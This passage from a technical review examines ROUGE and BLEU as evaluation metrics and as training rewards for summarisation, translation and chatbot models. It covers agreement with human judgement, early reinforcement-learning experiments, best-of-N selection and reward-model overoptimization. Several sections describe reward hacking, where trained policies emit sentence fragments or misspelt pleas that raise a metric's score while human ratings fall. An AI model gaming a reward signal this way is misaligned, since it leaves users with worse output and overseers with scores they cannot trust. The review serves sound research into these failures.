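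The exact figures are uncertain because a fifth of the summaries are the references themselves. Each would match itself perfectly, and the paper does not explain how the metrics scored them.

Noise in the ratings cannot explain all of ROUGE's shortfall. Böhm and colleagues trained a small model on some of the ratings, and it reached a Spearman correlation of 0.505 with the rest, although it saw only the article and the summary. The ratings therefore contained much information about quality that ROUGE missed.

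ROUGE has a better reputation for ranking whole systems, but its reliability there also depends on how different the systems are. In *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) estimated ROUGE's correlation with human judgement using only pairs of systems whose scores differed by the small amounts common in practice. Their best estimate was near zero.

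### Translations

Translation researchers run large comparisons of automatic scores with human judgements every year. In *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025) tested 48 automatic raters on 16 language pairs, with around 20 translation systems per language pair. Where reference translations were available, BLEU put 76.7% of the pairs of systems in the same order as people did.

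When comparing translations of the same passage, BLEU's accuracy was 54.3%. Accuracy here also counts correct predictions that people scored two translations equally, so chance is not 50%. One baseline uses only the source text, so it has to give every translation of that text the same score. Its accuracy of 19.3% should be roughly the share of pairs that people scored equally, which would put a coin flip at about 40%. Another baseline, trained on earlier human ratings, uses only the translation and reaches 49.4%. BLEU, which compares the translation with a professional translator's version, was about five points more accurate.

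The gap between systems and single texts was even clearer for language models. GPT-4.1, prompted to grade translations, ranked pairs of systems correctly 84.9% of the time, the best result of all, but scored only 48.9% on single passages. The top three metrics on single passages all compare translations with references, and YiSi-1 led with 55.8%. chrF counts shared runs of characters, while the other two compare embeddings.

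This was surprising because trained metrics had won in recent years, and Lavie and colleagues could not explain it. They point out that the 2025 passages were longer and harder, and that the translations varied more in quality. The selection of texts may also have contributed. People rated only the half of the passages whose translations differed most according to chrF, so the rated translations differed more in wording than usual.

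How well metrics agree with people depends on the texts being scored. *Evaluating LLM-Based Translation of a Low-Resource Technical Language* (2026) compared metrics with expert judgements of translations of the Greek physician Galen. ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.34 with those judgements, close to the figure for news summaries, but BERTScore reached 0.75. Some translations that the experts considered nearly perfect scored below 0.20 on BLEU. The sample was small, and according to the study, the correlations depend closely on how widely the translations vary in quality.

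### BLEU and the votes of chatbot users

Before using BLEU as a training reward, Chang and colleagues tested it against human preferences and got much better results. Their data came from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a request to two language models and vote for the better answer. They removed ties and very short or long texts, drew 900 conversations, and kept the 889 for which every model asked to write a reference answer produced a valid one. For each pair of answers, they checked whether the user had preferred the one with the higher score.

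| Grader | Agreement with users |
|---|---|
| BLEU, one reference by Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 60.9% |
| Always prefer the longer answer | 65.1% |
| BLEU, one reference by Gemini-2.5-Pro | 69.5% |
| BLEU, one reference by Claude-3.7-Sonnet or GPT-4o | over 72% |
| BLEU, five references | 74.2% |
| Reward model with 8 billion parameters | 76.7% |
| Reward model with 27 billion parameters | 77.6% |

The paper's introduction gives 75.6% for the larger reward model instead of 77.6%, and the difference is unexplained. With 889 pairs, each percentage has a margin of error of about three points, so BLEU with five references may be nearly as good as either reward model. BLEU is clearly better than preferring the longer answer, but that rule ignores what the answers say and still has more than 60% of BLEU's advantage over a coin flip.

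Some of BLEU's success may also come from length. Claude's references were on average 1.6 times as long as the answers, so the brevity penalty would usually lower the score of the shorter of the two answers more. Length can't explain all of it, because neither the brevity penalty nor the n-gram precision reached high agreement alone.

BLEU's agreement with users depends heavily on the references. When a very small model wrote them, BLEU agreed with users less often than the length rule did. BLEU measures resemblance to the reference, so most of its information about quality has to come from the model that wrote the reference. A developer who wants 74% agreement therefore needs access to models that can already answer the requests well.

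A strong model's answer can still be a poor reference if its length is wrong. Gemini's references were 4.5 times as long as the answers being scored, which probably explains why they worked less well than Claude's. Overall, the correlation between length mismatch and BLEU's agreement with users was −0.78.

Agreement rose as the researchers added references, up to five. This doesn't isolate the effect of the number of references, because the mix of models that wrote them also changed. The smallest set contained references by Gemini and DeepSeek-V3, and Claude's was added fourth. Using five references raised agreement by at most about two points over a single reference by Claude or GPT-4o.

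ROUGE-L and BERTScore agreed with users about as often as BLEU did. Averaging BLEU with a reward model's score, after putting both on the same scale, beat either one alone, which suggests that their errors only partly overlap. In a larger sample of 18,219 conversations, with Claude's answers as references, BLEU came closest to the reward models on writing and code but did badly on mathematics and reasoning.

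### Why the results differ

ROUGE's correlation of 0.3 on news summaries corresponds to about 60% pairwise agreement by the rough conversion above, well below BLEU's 74% on chatbot answers. The choice of formula explains little of this gap, since ROUGE and BLEU did about equally well within each study.

One likely reason is that the tasks differ. All summaries of an article draw on the same text, so even bad ones share many words with the reference. Answers to a chatbot user can differ in more basic ways, such as when one gets a fact wrong or ignores the requested format. The better answer is then more likely to share words with a good reference.

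The references also differ. Böhm and colleagues used one human-written summary per article, while Chang and colleagues used references written by some of the strongest models of 2025 to score answers from conversations published in 2023. An answer that resembled the reference therefore resembled the work of a model usually much better than either of the two whose answers the user saw. With references written by the weakest model, BLEU's agreement on the same pairs was 60.9%, about the same as on the news summaries.

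The gap in quality between the two texts probably also matters. Chatbot Arena pairs different models, which may differ greatly in strength, and Chang and colleagues dropped the pairs that users had called a tie. The news summary comparisons still included pairs that were close in quality.

Of these studies, only Chang and colleagues' test of different references varied one factor at a time, so how much each factor contributes remains unknown. The comparison is not encouraging for customer support, because a company's stored replies come from agents of varying skill and may be closer to the single news reference than to five answers by leading models.

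### How far people agree with each other

No grader can agree with every human judgement, because people disagree among themselves. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, cites 73% agreement between raters for SEAHORSE, a collection of more than 100,000 human judgements of summaries in several languages. When Gehrmann gave language models the raters' instructions and had them judge whether a summary was attributable to its article, they matched the human answer between 70% and 74% of the time. Two of the models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time, more often than they agreed with people.

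A grader can agree with a human rater more often than two raters agree with each other, so the raters' agreement rate isn't necessarily the upper limit people often take it to be. Suppose a yes-or-no question has a right answer and each rater independently gives it with probability $q$. Two raters then agree with probability $q^2+(1-q)^2$. If they agree 73% of the time, $q$ is about 0.84, so a perfect grader would match a single rater 84% of the time. This calculation doesn't apply if raters disagree because they want different things, since the question then has no right answer.

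Averaging several ratings, as Böhm and colleagues did, removes some of the noise and raises the maximum agreement a score can reach. The Chatbot Arena comparison used one preference label per pair, so it doesn't show how often a second user would have voted the same way. The reward models' 77.6% could therefore be close to the maximum or well short of it.

People disagree more when the answers are similar. Chang and colleagues later had two people compare answers from two versions of the same model, one trained with BLEU and the other with a reward model. Both raters stated a preference on 63 pairs. On those pairs, Cohen's kappa was only 0.34, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If each rater chose the two versions about equally often, they agreed on about two pairs in three.

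### Ranking answers from one policy

Böhm, Lavie, Chang and their colleagues all compared texts from different systems. GRPO has to rank several answers that one policy wrote to the same prompt, and these will often be closer in quality. A metric that separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's may be of little use for ranking them.

Agreement could be much lower when the two answers are closer in quality. If the error in a metric's comparison of two answers is normally distributed, an agreement rate of 74% corresponds to a quality difference of 0.65 standard deviations of that error. Agreement would fall to 63% if the difference were half as large, and to 56% if it were a quarter as large.

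Agreement may fall more slowly than in this calculation, and it might not fall at all. Answers from one policy tend to have a similar style and length, so errors due to style and length may shrink along with the differences in quality.

Evidence from translation suggests that the errors do not shrink fast enough. *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?* (Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) compared English–German translations of the same source text. BLEU's correlation with expert ratings was 0.303, almost the same as ROUGE's on news summaries. The correlation fell to 0.146 when the researchers kept only source texts for which every translation was free of major errors.

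Correlations also fell for metrics with much better overall results. COMET, which is trained on human ratings, had a correlation of 0.584 when Agrawal and colleagues pooled translations of different texts. This fell to 0.461 for translations of the same text, and to 0.202 when all of those translations were good. Some of the last drop is hard to avoid, since good translations have similar ratings and often tie. But the same problem arises in training when a grader scores a policy that already writes good answers.

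These translations still came from different systems, so it is an inference that the same pattern holds for samples from one policy. The inference fits an early training experiment on summaries, in which ROUGE's agreement with people fell from about 57% to 50% as the policy improved.

A developer can measure agreement directly by drawing several answers per prompt from the policy, having people rank them, and counting how often the metric agrees. Agreement on other models' answers is a weak substitute. Chang and colleagues trained the same model with references from five sources. Across the five, the correlation between a source's agreement with users and the trained model's benchmark results was only 0.34, which could easily be chance with so few data points.

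## Early training experiments with ROUGE and BLEU as the reward

Scores on existing texts cannot show what a policy will write once it is trained to score highly. Between 2015 and 2020, several research groups trained translation and summarisation systems with BLEU or ROUGE as the reward, and some then asked people to judge the output. Most of these systems were small recurrent networks, an older design that processes a text one word at a time. The papers multiply both metrics by 100, so a ROUGE-1 score of 0.40 appears as 40.

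### Why researchers trained on the metric

In 2015, developers usually trained a text model to predict the next word of a reference text from the correct words before it. They then tested the model by having it write a whole text and scoring the result with BLEU or ROUGE. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) described two mismatches between this training and the test. First, the model always continues from correct words during training but from its own words in use, so an early mistake can lead to more. They called this problem exposure bias. Second, the training objective scores one word at a time, while BLEU and ROUGE score the finished text.

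Reinforcement learning addresses both problems because the model writes its own text and receives the metric's score for it. But there are so many possible texts that a model that starts out choosing at random among some 10,000 words almost never writes anything worth reinforcing, and Ranzato and colleagues could not get such training to converge. Their method, MIXER, therefore starts with a model already trained to predict the next word. At first it applies reinforcement learning to only the last two or three words of each text and keeps next-word training for the rest. It then extends reinforcement learning backward in steps until it covers the whole text.

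MIXER raised ROUGE-2 from 13.01 to 16.22 on writing headlines from the first sentence of a news article. It raised BLEU from 17.74 to 20.73 on translating talks from German to English, and from 27.8 to 29.16 on captioning images. Ranzato and colleagues concluded that optimising the metric used at test time is important, but they reported no human ratings.

In the headline-writing experiment, training on BLEU raised the BLEU score from 8.16 to 9.32 and also raised ROUGE-2 to 15.1. Training on ROUGE-2 from the same baseline, however, lowered BLEU to 5.80. Both metrics compare the headlines with the same references, so a general improvement should have raised both. The ROUGE-2 reward measured only recall, so the model may have learned just to write longer headlines.

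### BLEU rose but human ratings did not

A year later, *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) applied the method to a much larger system. BLEU works poorly on single sentences, so the paper used a variant called GLEU as the reward. GLEU counts all matching sequences of one to four words together, divides that count separately by the total number of such sequences in the output and in the reference, and takes the lower result. This avoids BLEU's frequent zero scores but not its other faults. In the refund example, GLEU gives the false negated copy 0.63 and the true paraphrase 0.08.

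For each source sentence, the system drew 15 translations and subtracted their average reward from each one's reward, as GRPO later did. The researchers also kept some ordinary next-word training in the objective and stopped training when BLEU on separate test sentences no longer improved.

*An In-depth Walkthrough on Evolution of Neural Machine Translation* (2020), a review, reports that reinforcement learning raised the BLEU scores of combinations of eight models from 40.35 to 41.16 for English to French and from 26.20 to 26.30 for English to German. Despite the higher BLEU score, people rated the French translations almost the same in a side-by-side evaluation, giving an average of 4.46 to the system without reinforcement learning and 4.44 to the system with it.

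Another result in the Google paper may help explain this. The researchers had adjusted the program's search for a probable translation in two ways, correcting a bias towards short translations and favouring those that cover the whole source sentence. For a single English–French model without reinforcement learning, these adjustments raised BLEU from 30.3 to 31.4. After reinforcement learning, they raised it only from 32.0 to 32.2. The researchers attribute the smaller gain to the model having already learned not to leave things out, since omissions lower the reward. That is a real improvement, but the adjusted search provided much of it without reinforcement learning. With the best settings for each model, the advantage of reinforcement learning therefore shrank from 1.7 points to 0.8.

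### ROUGE rose and readability fell

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, found that using ROUGE as the reward did clear harm. They trained a recurrent network to summarise articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. The articles averaged 632 tokens and the reference summaries 53. They first trained the network to reproduce the references, then continued training it in two ways.

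One version learned only from a ROUGE-L reward. For each article, the network wrote one summary by sampling and another by always choosing the most probable word. Training made the sampled summary more likely if it had the higher ROUGE-L score and less likely if it had the lower one. The other version minimised a mixture of two losses:

$$L_{\mathrm{mixed}}=\gamma L_{\mathrm{rl}}+(1-\gamma)L_{\mathrm{ml}},\qquad \gamma=0.9984$$

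Here $L_{\mathrm{rl}}$ is the loss for the ROUGE-L reward and $L_{\mathrm{ml}}$ is the ordinary loss for predicting the next word of the reference summary.

The researchers then showed people all three models' summaries of 100 test articles, without saying which model wrote which. Five people rated each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it was) and relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article).

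| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| References only | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Then ROUGE-L reward only | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Then both together | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained only on the reward had the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores, but people rated it worst on both questions. The paper's abstract reports the ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 and the favourable human evaluation as results of "our model", although the score came from the reward-only model and the favourable ratings were for the mixed one.

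Paulus and colleagues print an example about the racing driver Jenson Button, who missed a race in Bahrain because of a technical failure. The summary from the reward-only model begins with two good sentences and then breaks into fragments: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." Its ROUGE-1 score was 50.00, compared with 41.58 for the model trained only on references and 44.00 for the mixed model. The summary also has Button finishing ahead of Nico Rosberg, though he never started the race. The reference uses nearly the same words about Lewis Hamilton, so they count towards the score even though the summary applies them to the wrong driver. The researchers report that short, cut-off sentences towards the end were this model's most common readability problem.

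The F1 formula suggests why such fragments are worth adding. Suppose that a summary has $m$ matching words and that the summary and the reference have $s$ words in total, so that F1 is $2m/s$. If the model adds a word that matches with probability $q$, the expected score becomes $2(m+q)/(s+1)$. This is higher than before whenever

$$q>\frac{m}{s}=\frac{F_1}{2}$$

At a ROUGE-L score of 0.39, a word is worth adding if it has more than about a 20% chance of matching. Common words such as "in", "and" and "the" can easily exceed that if the reference still has unmatched copies of them, whether or not they complete a sentence.

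When Paulus and colleagues used ROUGE-2 as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often ended abruptly. ROUGE-2 scores were around 0.16, so by the same calculation a new word pair needs only an 8% chance of matching to be worth adding. But word pairs match less often than single words, so the low threshold may be only part of the explanation.

### What the mixed objective fixed

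Next-word training discourages fragments because the reference summaries rarely contain them. Its loss has more influence than its small weight suggests when $\gamma$ is 0.9984. The reward loss contains the difference between two ROUGE-L scores, which is often small and can be positive or negative, while the next-word loss always pulls the model towards the reference. The KL penalty in later recipes has much the same purpose, but it pulls towards a frozen model instead of human-written summaries.

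The mixed model kept about half of the gain in ROUGE-1, and people rated it slightly above the model trained only on references. This is some evidence that a ROUGE reward can help when another objective keeps the text readable, but it is weaker than the evidence that the reward does harm when used alone. If single ratings have a standard deviation of about two points, then with 500 ratings per model, the difference between two models has a standard error of roughly 0.13 points. The mixed model's advantages of 0.28 and 0.31 points are a little over twice the standard error, while the reward-only model's loss of 2.58 points in readability is about 20 times the standard error.

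Better grammar also did not guarantee accuracy. In the Button example, the mixed model wrote complete sentences, but one called Button another driver's "team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain", which is nonsense. The model trained only on references made up a visit by Button to Azerbaijan.

### Choosing sentences instead of words

Chen and Bansal (2018), in *Fast Abstractive Summarization with Reinforce-Selected Sentence Rewriting*, avoided the fragments by using the reward to train only part of their summariser. An extractor network picks sentences from the article, and a rewriter network shortens and paraphrases each one. They first trained both networks without reinforcement learning, then trained the extractor with a ROUGE reward while keeping the rewriter fixed.

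For each sentence the extractor picked, its reward was the ROUGE-L score of the rewritten sentence against a sentence of the reference summary. The extractor could also stop, and the reward for stopping was the ROUGE-1 score of the whole summary. Extra sentences received no reward, so there was no incentive to keep adding them.

This training raised ROUGE-1 from 38.38 to 40.04 and METEOR, which was not part of the reward, from 19.39 to 21.00. A further step that removes repeated phrases raised ROUGE-1 to 40.88. Chen and Bansal then had three people compare each of 100 final summaries with one from an earlier system by See and colleagues, which had no ROUGE reward. People judged the new summaries more readable in 133 comparisons and less readable in 128, with 39 ties. They judged them more relevant in 137 and less relevant in 120, with 43 ties.

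Both differences are small enough to be due to chance, so the ratings support only the claim that the new system was about as readable as a conventional one. Nobody rated the system before reinforcement learning, so we don't know whether people would have noticed the gain in ROUGE. The system's design is better evidence that the reward did not damage the sentences, because the network that generated them was not trained with that reward.

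The restriction removes a huge number of possible outputs. Paulus and colleagues' network could choose from 50,000 words at every step, which allows about $10^{249}$ different texts of 53 words, nearly all of them gibberish. An extractor that picks four different sentences from a 30-sentence article, in any order, has 657,720 options, all made of whole sentences. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, whether a proxy is hackable depends on which policies are allowed, and Chen and Bansal's restriction excludes those for which ROUGE and readability disagree most.

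They did not remove every disagreement. When the system used the extracted sentences without rewriting them, the reward raised ROUGE-1 from 40.17 to 41.47 but lowered METEOR from 22.81 to 22.35. The restriction also prevents the reward from teaching the rewriter to write better. A support system that picks from approved replies would have the same strengths and weaknesses. It could never send a customer a string of fragments, but it could still learn to send a well-written refund confirmation to someone whose refund had failed.

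### Selecting the best of many summaries

Reinforcement learning changes both the policy and the text it writes, so it is hard to tell whether a bad result comes from the metric or from unstable training. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) isolated the metric's effect with best-of-N selection, which involves no further training. The model writes $N$ summaries of the same text, a grader scores them, and the program keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger $N$ means more optimisation pressure.

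The KL divergence between the selected answers and the original policy's answers has a simple formula. Let $F(y)$ be the probability that a random answer scores below answer $y$. If ties are negligible, selection multiplies the probability of $y$ by $N F(y)^{N-1}$, because any of the $N$ answers could be $y$ and the other $N-1$ must all score lower. The divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers. For the best of $N$ answers, the average of $\log F$ is $-1/N$, so

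$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}=\log N+(N-1)\Big(-\frac1N\Big)=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

For $N=64$, the natural logarithm is 4.16 and the fraction is 0.98, so the divergence is about 3.2. For $N=2048$, the largest value that Stiennon and colleagues tested, it is only 6.6. Selection therefore cannot move the policy far, and every summary it returns is one that the original model could have written.

Researchers at OpenAI used Reddit posts and the short summaries that the posters had added. They sampled summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on the posters' summaries, then selected the best by ROUGE or by one of three reward models trained on people's choices between summaries. Paid labellers compared the selected summaries with the posters' own.

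Selecting by ROUGE improved the summaries less than selecting by any of the reward models. With ROUGE, quality also stopped improving at a smaller $N$ and then declined faster. Unstable training cannot explain these results, because no training took place. ROUGE did worse even though it was computed against the human-written reference, while the reward models were given only the post and the summary.

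Using ROUGE as the reward also limits how often people can prefer a model's summaries to the references. An exact copy of the reference gets the highest possible ROUGE score, and labellers comparing the two would have no preference, so even a model that optimised ROUGE perfectly would be preferred only 50% of the time. A reward model trained on human preferences has no such limit. When Stiennon and colleagues used one to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning, labellers preferred its summaries to the references 61% of the time. For a model ten times as large, trained only on the references, the rate was 43%. The models that labellers preferred had slightly lower ROUGE scores than those trained on references, so a developer choosing between them by ROUGE would have picked the one whose summaries labellers liked less.

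Some of the advantage came from length, since the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries. For the 6.7-billion-parameter models, length explained about a third of the gap between training on feedback and training on reference summaries. After a correction for length, labellers still preferred the feedback model's summaries to the references about 65% of the time.

### Agreement on a better policy's samples

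Stiennon and colleagues also measured how often ROUGE agreed with labellers about which of two summaries from the same policy was better, which is the comparison that matters for GRPO. The table gives the results for two 6.7-billion-parameter policies, one trained on reference summaries and the other with the reward model.

| Compared with a labeller's choice | Policy trained on references | Policy trained on human feedback |
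|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | 56.9% | 49.9% |
| Always prefer the longer summary | 56.9% | 55.8% |
| 6.7-billion-parameter reward model | 69.7% | 62.3% |
| Another labeller | 70.8% | 60.4% |

ROUGE agreed with human judgement 57.7% of the time on samples from a smaller policy trained on references. On the better policy's samples, it did no better than chance, with a standard error of 2.1 points. Even on the smaller policy's samples, ROUGE did no better than preferring the longer summary.

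ROUGE accounts for only part of the drop. Labellers also agreed less with each other about the better policy's summaries, probably because the differences were smaller. The 60.4% figure is uncertain, however, with a standard error of almost six points. Labellers and the reward model still kept at least half of their advantage over chance, whereas ROUGE did no better than chance.

The better policy had not learned to exploit ROUGE either, since its training never used the metric. A simpler explanation is that ROUGE can detect some of the faults in poor summaries, such as missing the main topic. Once a policy rarely makes those mistakes, measuring overlap with one reference does not capture the remaining differences between its summaries. A ROUGE reward could therefore help a little at first and then stop helping, even without any reward hacking.

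### Reward models also fail under pressure

Optimising too strongly against a learned reward model also made summaries worse. Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an earlier reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths. Light optimisation improved the summaries. With stronger optimisation, labellers liked them less, even though the reward model predicted they would like them more.

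The most extreme policy had a KL divergence of about 250 from its starting point, compared with 14 for the final 6.7-billion-parameter policy. Its summary of a complaint about a broken fridge begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ends with a misspelt plea for help. Its summaries of unrelated posts reuse many of the same phrases. They are badly written but still convey roughly what each post is about.

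A separate test suggests where the pleas came from. The researchers took reference summaries from a part of Reddit where people share embarrassing stories rather than ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. A reward model of the same size as the exploited one preferred the version with the pointless question about two times in three. Reward models therefore have blind spots too, but different ones from ROUGE's. When the researchers swapped the roles of the people in a summary, which barely changes its ROUGE score, the reward models preferred the original more than 90% of the time.

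Reward models are also much more expensive than ROUGE. Labelling the data for the final ones took thousands of hours. In the early experiments on this task, summary quality peaked higher with a reward model than with ROUGE, and it took more optimisation before quality declined. Stiennon and colleagues note that Böhm and colleagues had also trained a summariser on a learned reward, with far fewer human judgements, and that people preferred its output to that of a policy trained on ROUGE.

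### The shape of the curve

Measuring the whole rise and fall requires far more human judgements than researchers can usually collect. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) therefore used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judges. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to general instructions. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models on these labels, optimised policies against the proxies, and tracked how the gold model scored the policies' answers.

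With $d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$ as the distance from the starting policy, the gold score followed two simple curves:

$$R_{\mathrm{best\text{-}of\text{-}}n}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ between methods and reward models. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ how much the proxy's errors reduce quality as optimisation continues. For best-of-n selection, quality peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to its starting level at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. For reinforcement learning, quality peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$ and returns to its starting level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. The proxy's score keeps rising throughout in both cases.

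Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to $n=1000$, and it correctly predicted results up to $n=60{,}000$. Larger proxy models and more training data gave higher peaks. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons learned almost nothing. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

Their results also qualify the usual advice to add a KL penalty. At a given distance from the starting policy, the gold score was the same whatever the strength of the penalty. The penalty therefore worked like stopping the run early, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their training settings. KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning moved the policy much further than best-of-n selection did to reach a similar result. Stiennon and colleagues had also observed this.

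Gao and colleagues measured quality with a gold model rather than people, and they did not test ROUGE. The best evidence that ROUGE follows a similar curve is the early peak that Stiennon and colleagues found with human labellers. The formula for reinforcement learning seems to apply more widely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that it also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model, when GPT-4 judges quality. Correcting for length did not prevent the decline in those experiments and may have made it worse.

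Random error alone cannot produce such a decline. If a proxy score is the true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a higher score selects partly for quality and partly for noise, in proportion to their variances. The expected gain in quality is then $r^2$ times the gain in the score, where $r$ is the correlation between the two. At ROUGE's correlation of about 0.3 on news summaries, quality would rise by only 9% of the gain in the score, but it would never fall. Gao and colleagues use this reasoning to argue that something other than such noise caused the decline in their experiments. It also applies to the summaries of Paulus and colleagues, whose readability and relevance both fell. ROUGE's errors there were systematic, because it gave credit for isolated words that happened to match the reference, and the policy learned to produce them.

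## Overlap rewards tested on current language models

The summarisers that produced fragmented text under a ROUGE reward were small networks trained for one task. Today's language models write fluent prose before reinforcement learning starts, and strong models can supply reference answers to almost any request. Several groups have therefore tried BLEU and ROUGE as rewards again since 2025, mostly with GRPO. They trained open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards.

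It matters whether training starts from a base model or an instruct model. A *base model* has learned only to predict text and often fails to respond to a request. An *instruct model* is a base model that its developer has already trained to follow instructions.

### BLEU against a reward model and SFT

Chang and colleagues took 50,000 prompts, most of them writing tasks, from the fine-tuning data released with *Tulu 3*. People wrote 45% of the reference answers, and language models such as ChatGPT wrote the rest. The researchers scored the starting model's answers with BLEU and kept the 5,000 prompts with the lowest scores. They then trained with GRPO for one pass through these prompts, which took 1,250 steps, sampling eight answers of up to 512 tokens per prompt. For comparison, they trained the same models with an 8-billion-parameter reward model, with random numbers as the reward, and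 with SFT on the reference answers.

GPT-4.1-mini, a language model from OpenAI, judged the results on four benchmarks of user requests. The table gives averages on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.3 | 30.1 | 29.1 |
| SFT, one pass | 40.0 | 32.2 | 33.2 |
| SFT, 1,250 steps | 45.8 | 37.7 | 32.1 |
| GRPO, random reward | 35.3 | 25.8 | – |
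| GRPO, BLEU | 44.6 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| GRPO, reward model | 45.9 | 36.2 | 31.6 |
| Developer's instruct model | 51.2 | 39.6 | 40.1 |

The two Qwen models started as base models. The Llama base model could barely handle chat requests, so the researchers first gave it one pass of SFT on all 50,000 prompts.

Training with BLEU as the reward came within 1.3 points of training with the reward model on the larger Qwen model and within 2.4 on the smaller one. On Llama, one pass of SFT did best, though all the methods scored within two points of each other. These are good results for a score that only counts matching word sequences.

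The comparison with SFT is less favourable to BLEU when SFT trains for longer. One pass over the data gives SFT only about 156 steps. When the researchers trained it for 1,250 steps, as many as GRPO had, it beat BLEU on both Qwen models and matched it on Llama. GRPO does more work per step because it must also generate the answers it learns from, and Chang and colleagues rightly say that no perfectly fair comparison exists. But a developer who has the references for a BLEU reward can also use them for SFT, which worked at least about as well in these experiments when given the longer training.

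BLEU's speed advantage is also much smaller over a whole training run than in scoring alone. Scoring an answer with BLEU can be almost 50 times as fast as with the 8-billion-parameter reward model, but most of the time in a training run goes into writing answers and updating the policy. Jiang and colleagues timed whole training steps and got 122 seconds with BLEU, 7% less than the 132 seconds with a reward model of that size.

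### Which prompts and references worked

The choice of prompts made a large difference. In runs on Qwen2.5-7B with only 1,000 prompts, Chang and colleagues got an average of 45.3 with the hardest prompts, 40.7 with random ones and 38.8 with medium ones. With the easiest prompts the average was 33.4, slightly below the untrained model's 34.3. Results with the reward model depended much less on which prompts were used.

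An example suggests why hard prompts suit BLEU. A user asked for four headlines about a new source of bio-energy, and the base model replied with Python code about fruit baskets, plus a stray Korean phrase. Any answer about bio-energy would share more words with the reference than that reply did. On prompts like this one, BLEU has to separate relevant answers from irrelevant ones, and word overlap does this well. On easy prompts the answers are already relevant, so differences in BLEU probably have more to do with wording.

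References from a stronger model helped only slightly. On the 1,000 hardest prompts, training with references by Claude-3.7-Sonnet gave an average of 42.4, compared with 41.9 for references by the far weaker Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The original mixture of human and model answers gave the highest average, 45.3, followed by a set of five references per prompt at 44.2.

Training with references by Gemini-2.5-Pro gave a score of only 34.6, no better than not training. Those references averaged 670 tokens, compared with 300 for Claude's, while the policy could write at most 512 during training. BLEU's brevity penalty may have trained the policy to keep writing until the limit cut it off, but that is a guess.

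Agreement with people did not predict which reward would train the best model. The average of BLEU and a reward model's score agreed with chatbot users more often than either alone, but training on it gave a score of 43.9, compared with 45.3 for BLEU alone. BERTScore and BLEU, each with five references, both gave 44.2. These gaps are small and appear to come from single runs, so they can't establish a ranking.

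### What two raters can establish

All of these scores come from a model judge. Chang and colleagues also had two people compare 120 pairs of answers. Each pair had one answer from Qwen2.5-7B trained with BLEU and one from the version trained with the reward model. The raters were co-authors who had not helped set up the comparison. They did not know which model had written which answer, and could call a tie. One rater found the BLEU-trained model's answer at least as good in 67.5% of pairs, and the other in 52.5%.

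These percentages count every tie in favour of BLEU, so they can overstate how often the raters preferred the BLEU model's version. The second rater's 52.5% is 63 of the 120 pairs, and the reward model's version won outright in the other 57. If more than six of the 63 were ties, this rater preferred the reward model's version more often. At this sample size, each percentage also has a margin of error of about nine points, and the two raters often disagreed (kappa 0.34).

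The result rules out a collapse like the one Paulus and colleagues saw, because raters would have rejected strings of fragments almost every time. It is too imprecise to show that BLEU works as well as a reward model. The raters also didn't see answers from the starting model or from SFT, so their judgements don't show that BLEU training improved anything.

Chang and colleagues removed opening words such as "Certainly!" before the comparison because they would have identified the model. The BLEU-trained model began 27% of its answers with "Certainly!", and its 3-billion-parameter counterpart began 52% that way. BLEU does not reward the word, which opens fewer than 1% of the references. They suspect that GRPO amplified a habit already latent in Qwen, so a policy can pick up mannerisms that its grader does not reward.

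VeriScore measures factual accuracy by splitting an answer into separate claims and checking each one against web search results. The model trained with BLEU scored higher than the one trained with a reward model on two sets of questions, by 89.0 to 87.0 and 54.2 to 50.5, and tied it on a third. Search results supported a larger share of the BLEU-trained model's claims on all three sets. This is evidence that BLEU can reward correct names and dates, but VeriScore does not check whether an answer addresses the question.

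One example in the paper shows how much that matters. When asked the age of the world's oldest living person, the BLEU-trained model answered with Kane Tanaka's name but never stated an age. It also got her birthday wrong and wrongly claimed that she was alive in October 2023. VeriScore still accepted at least 13 of the 19 claims it extracted, including that she had lived through the First World War. It extracted two copies of the claim that she had lived through the Great Depression, accepting one and rejecting the other.

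### A second test with a different result

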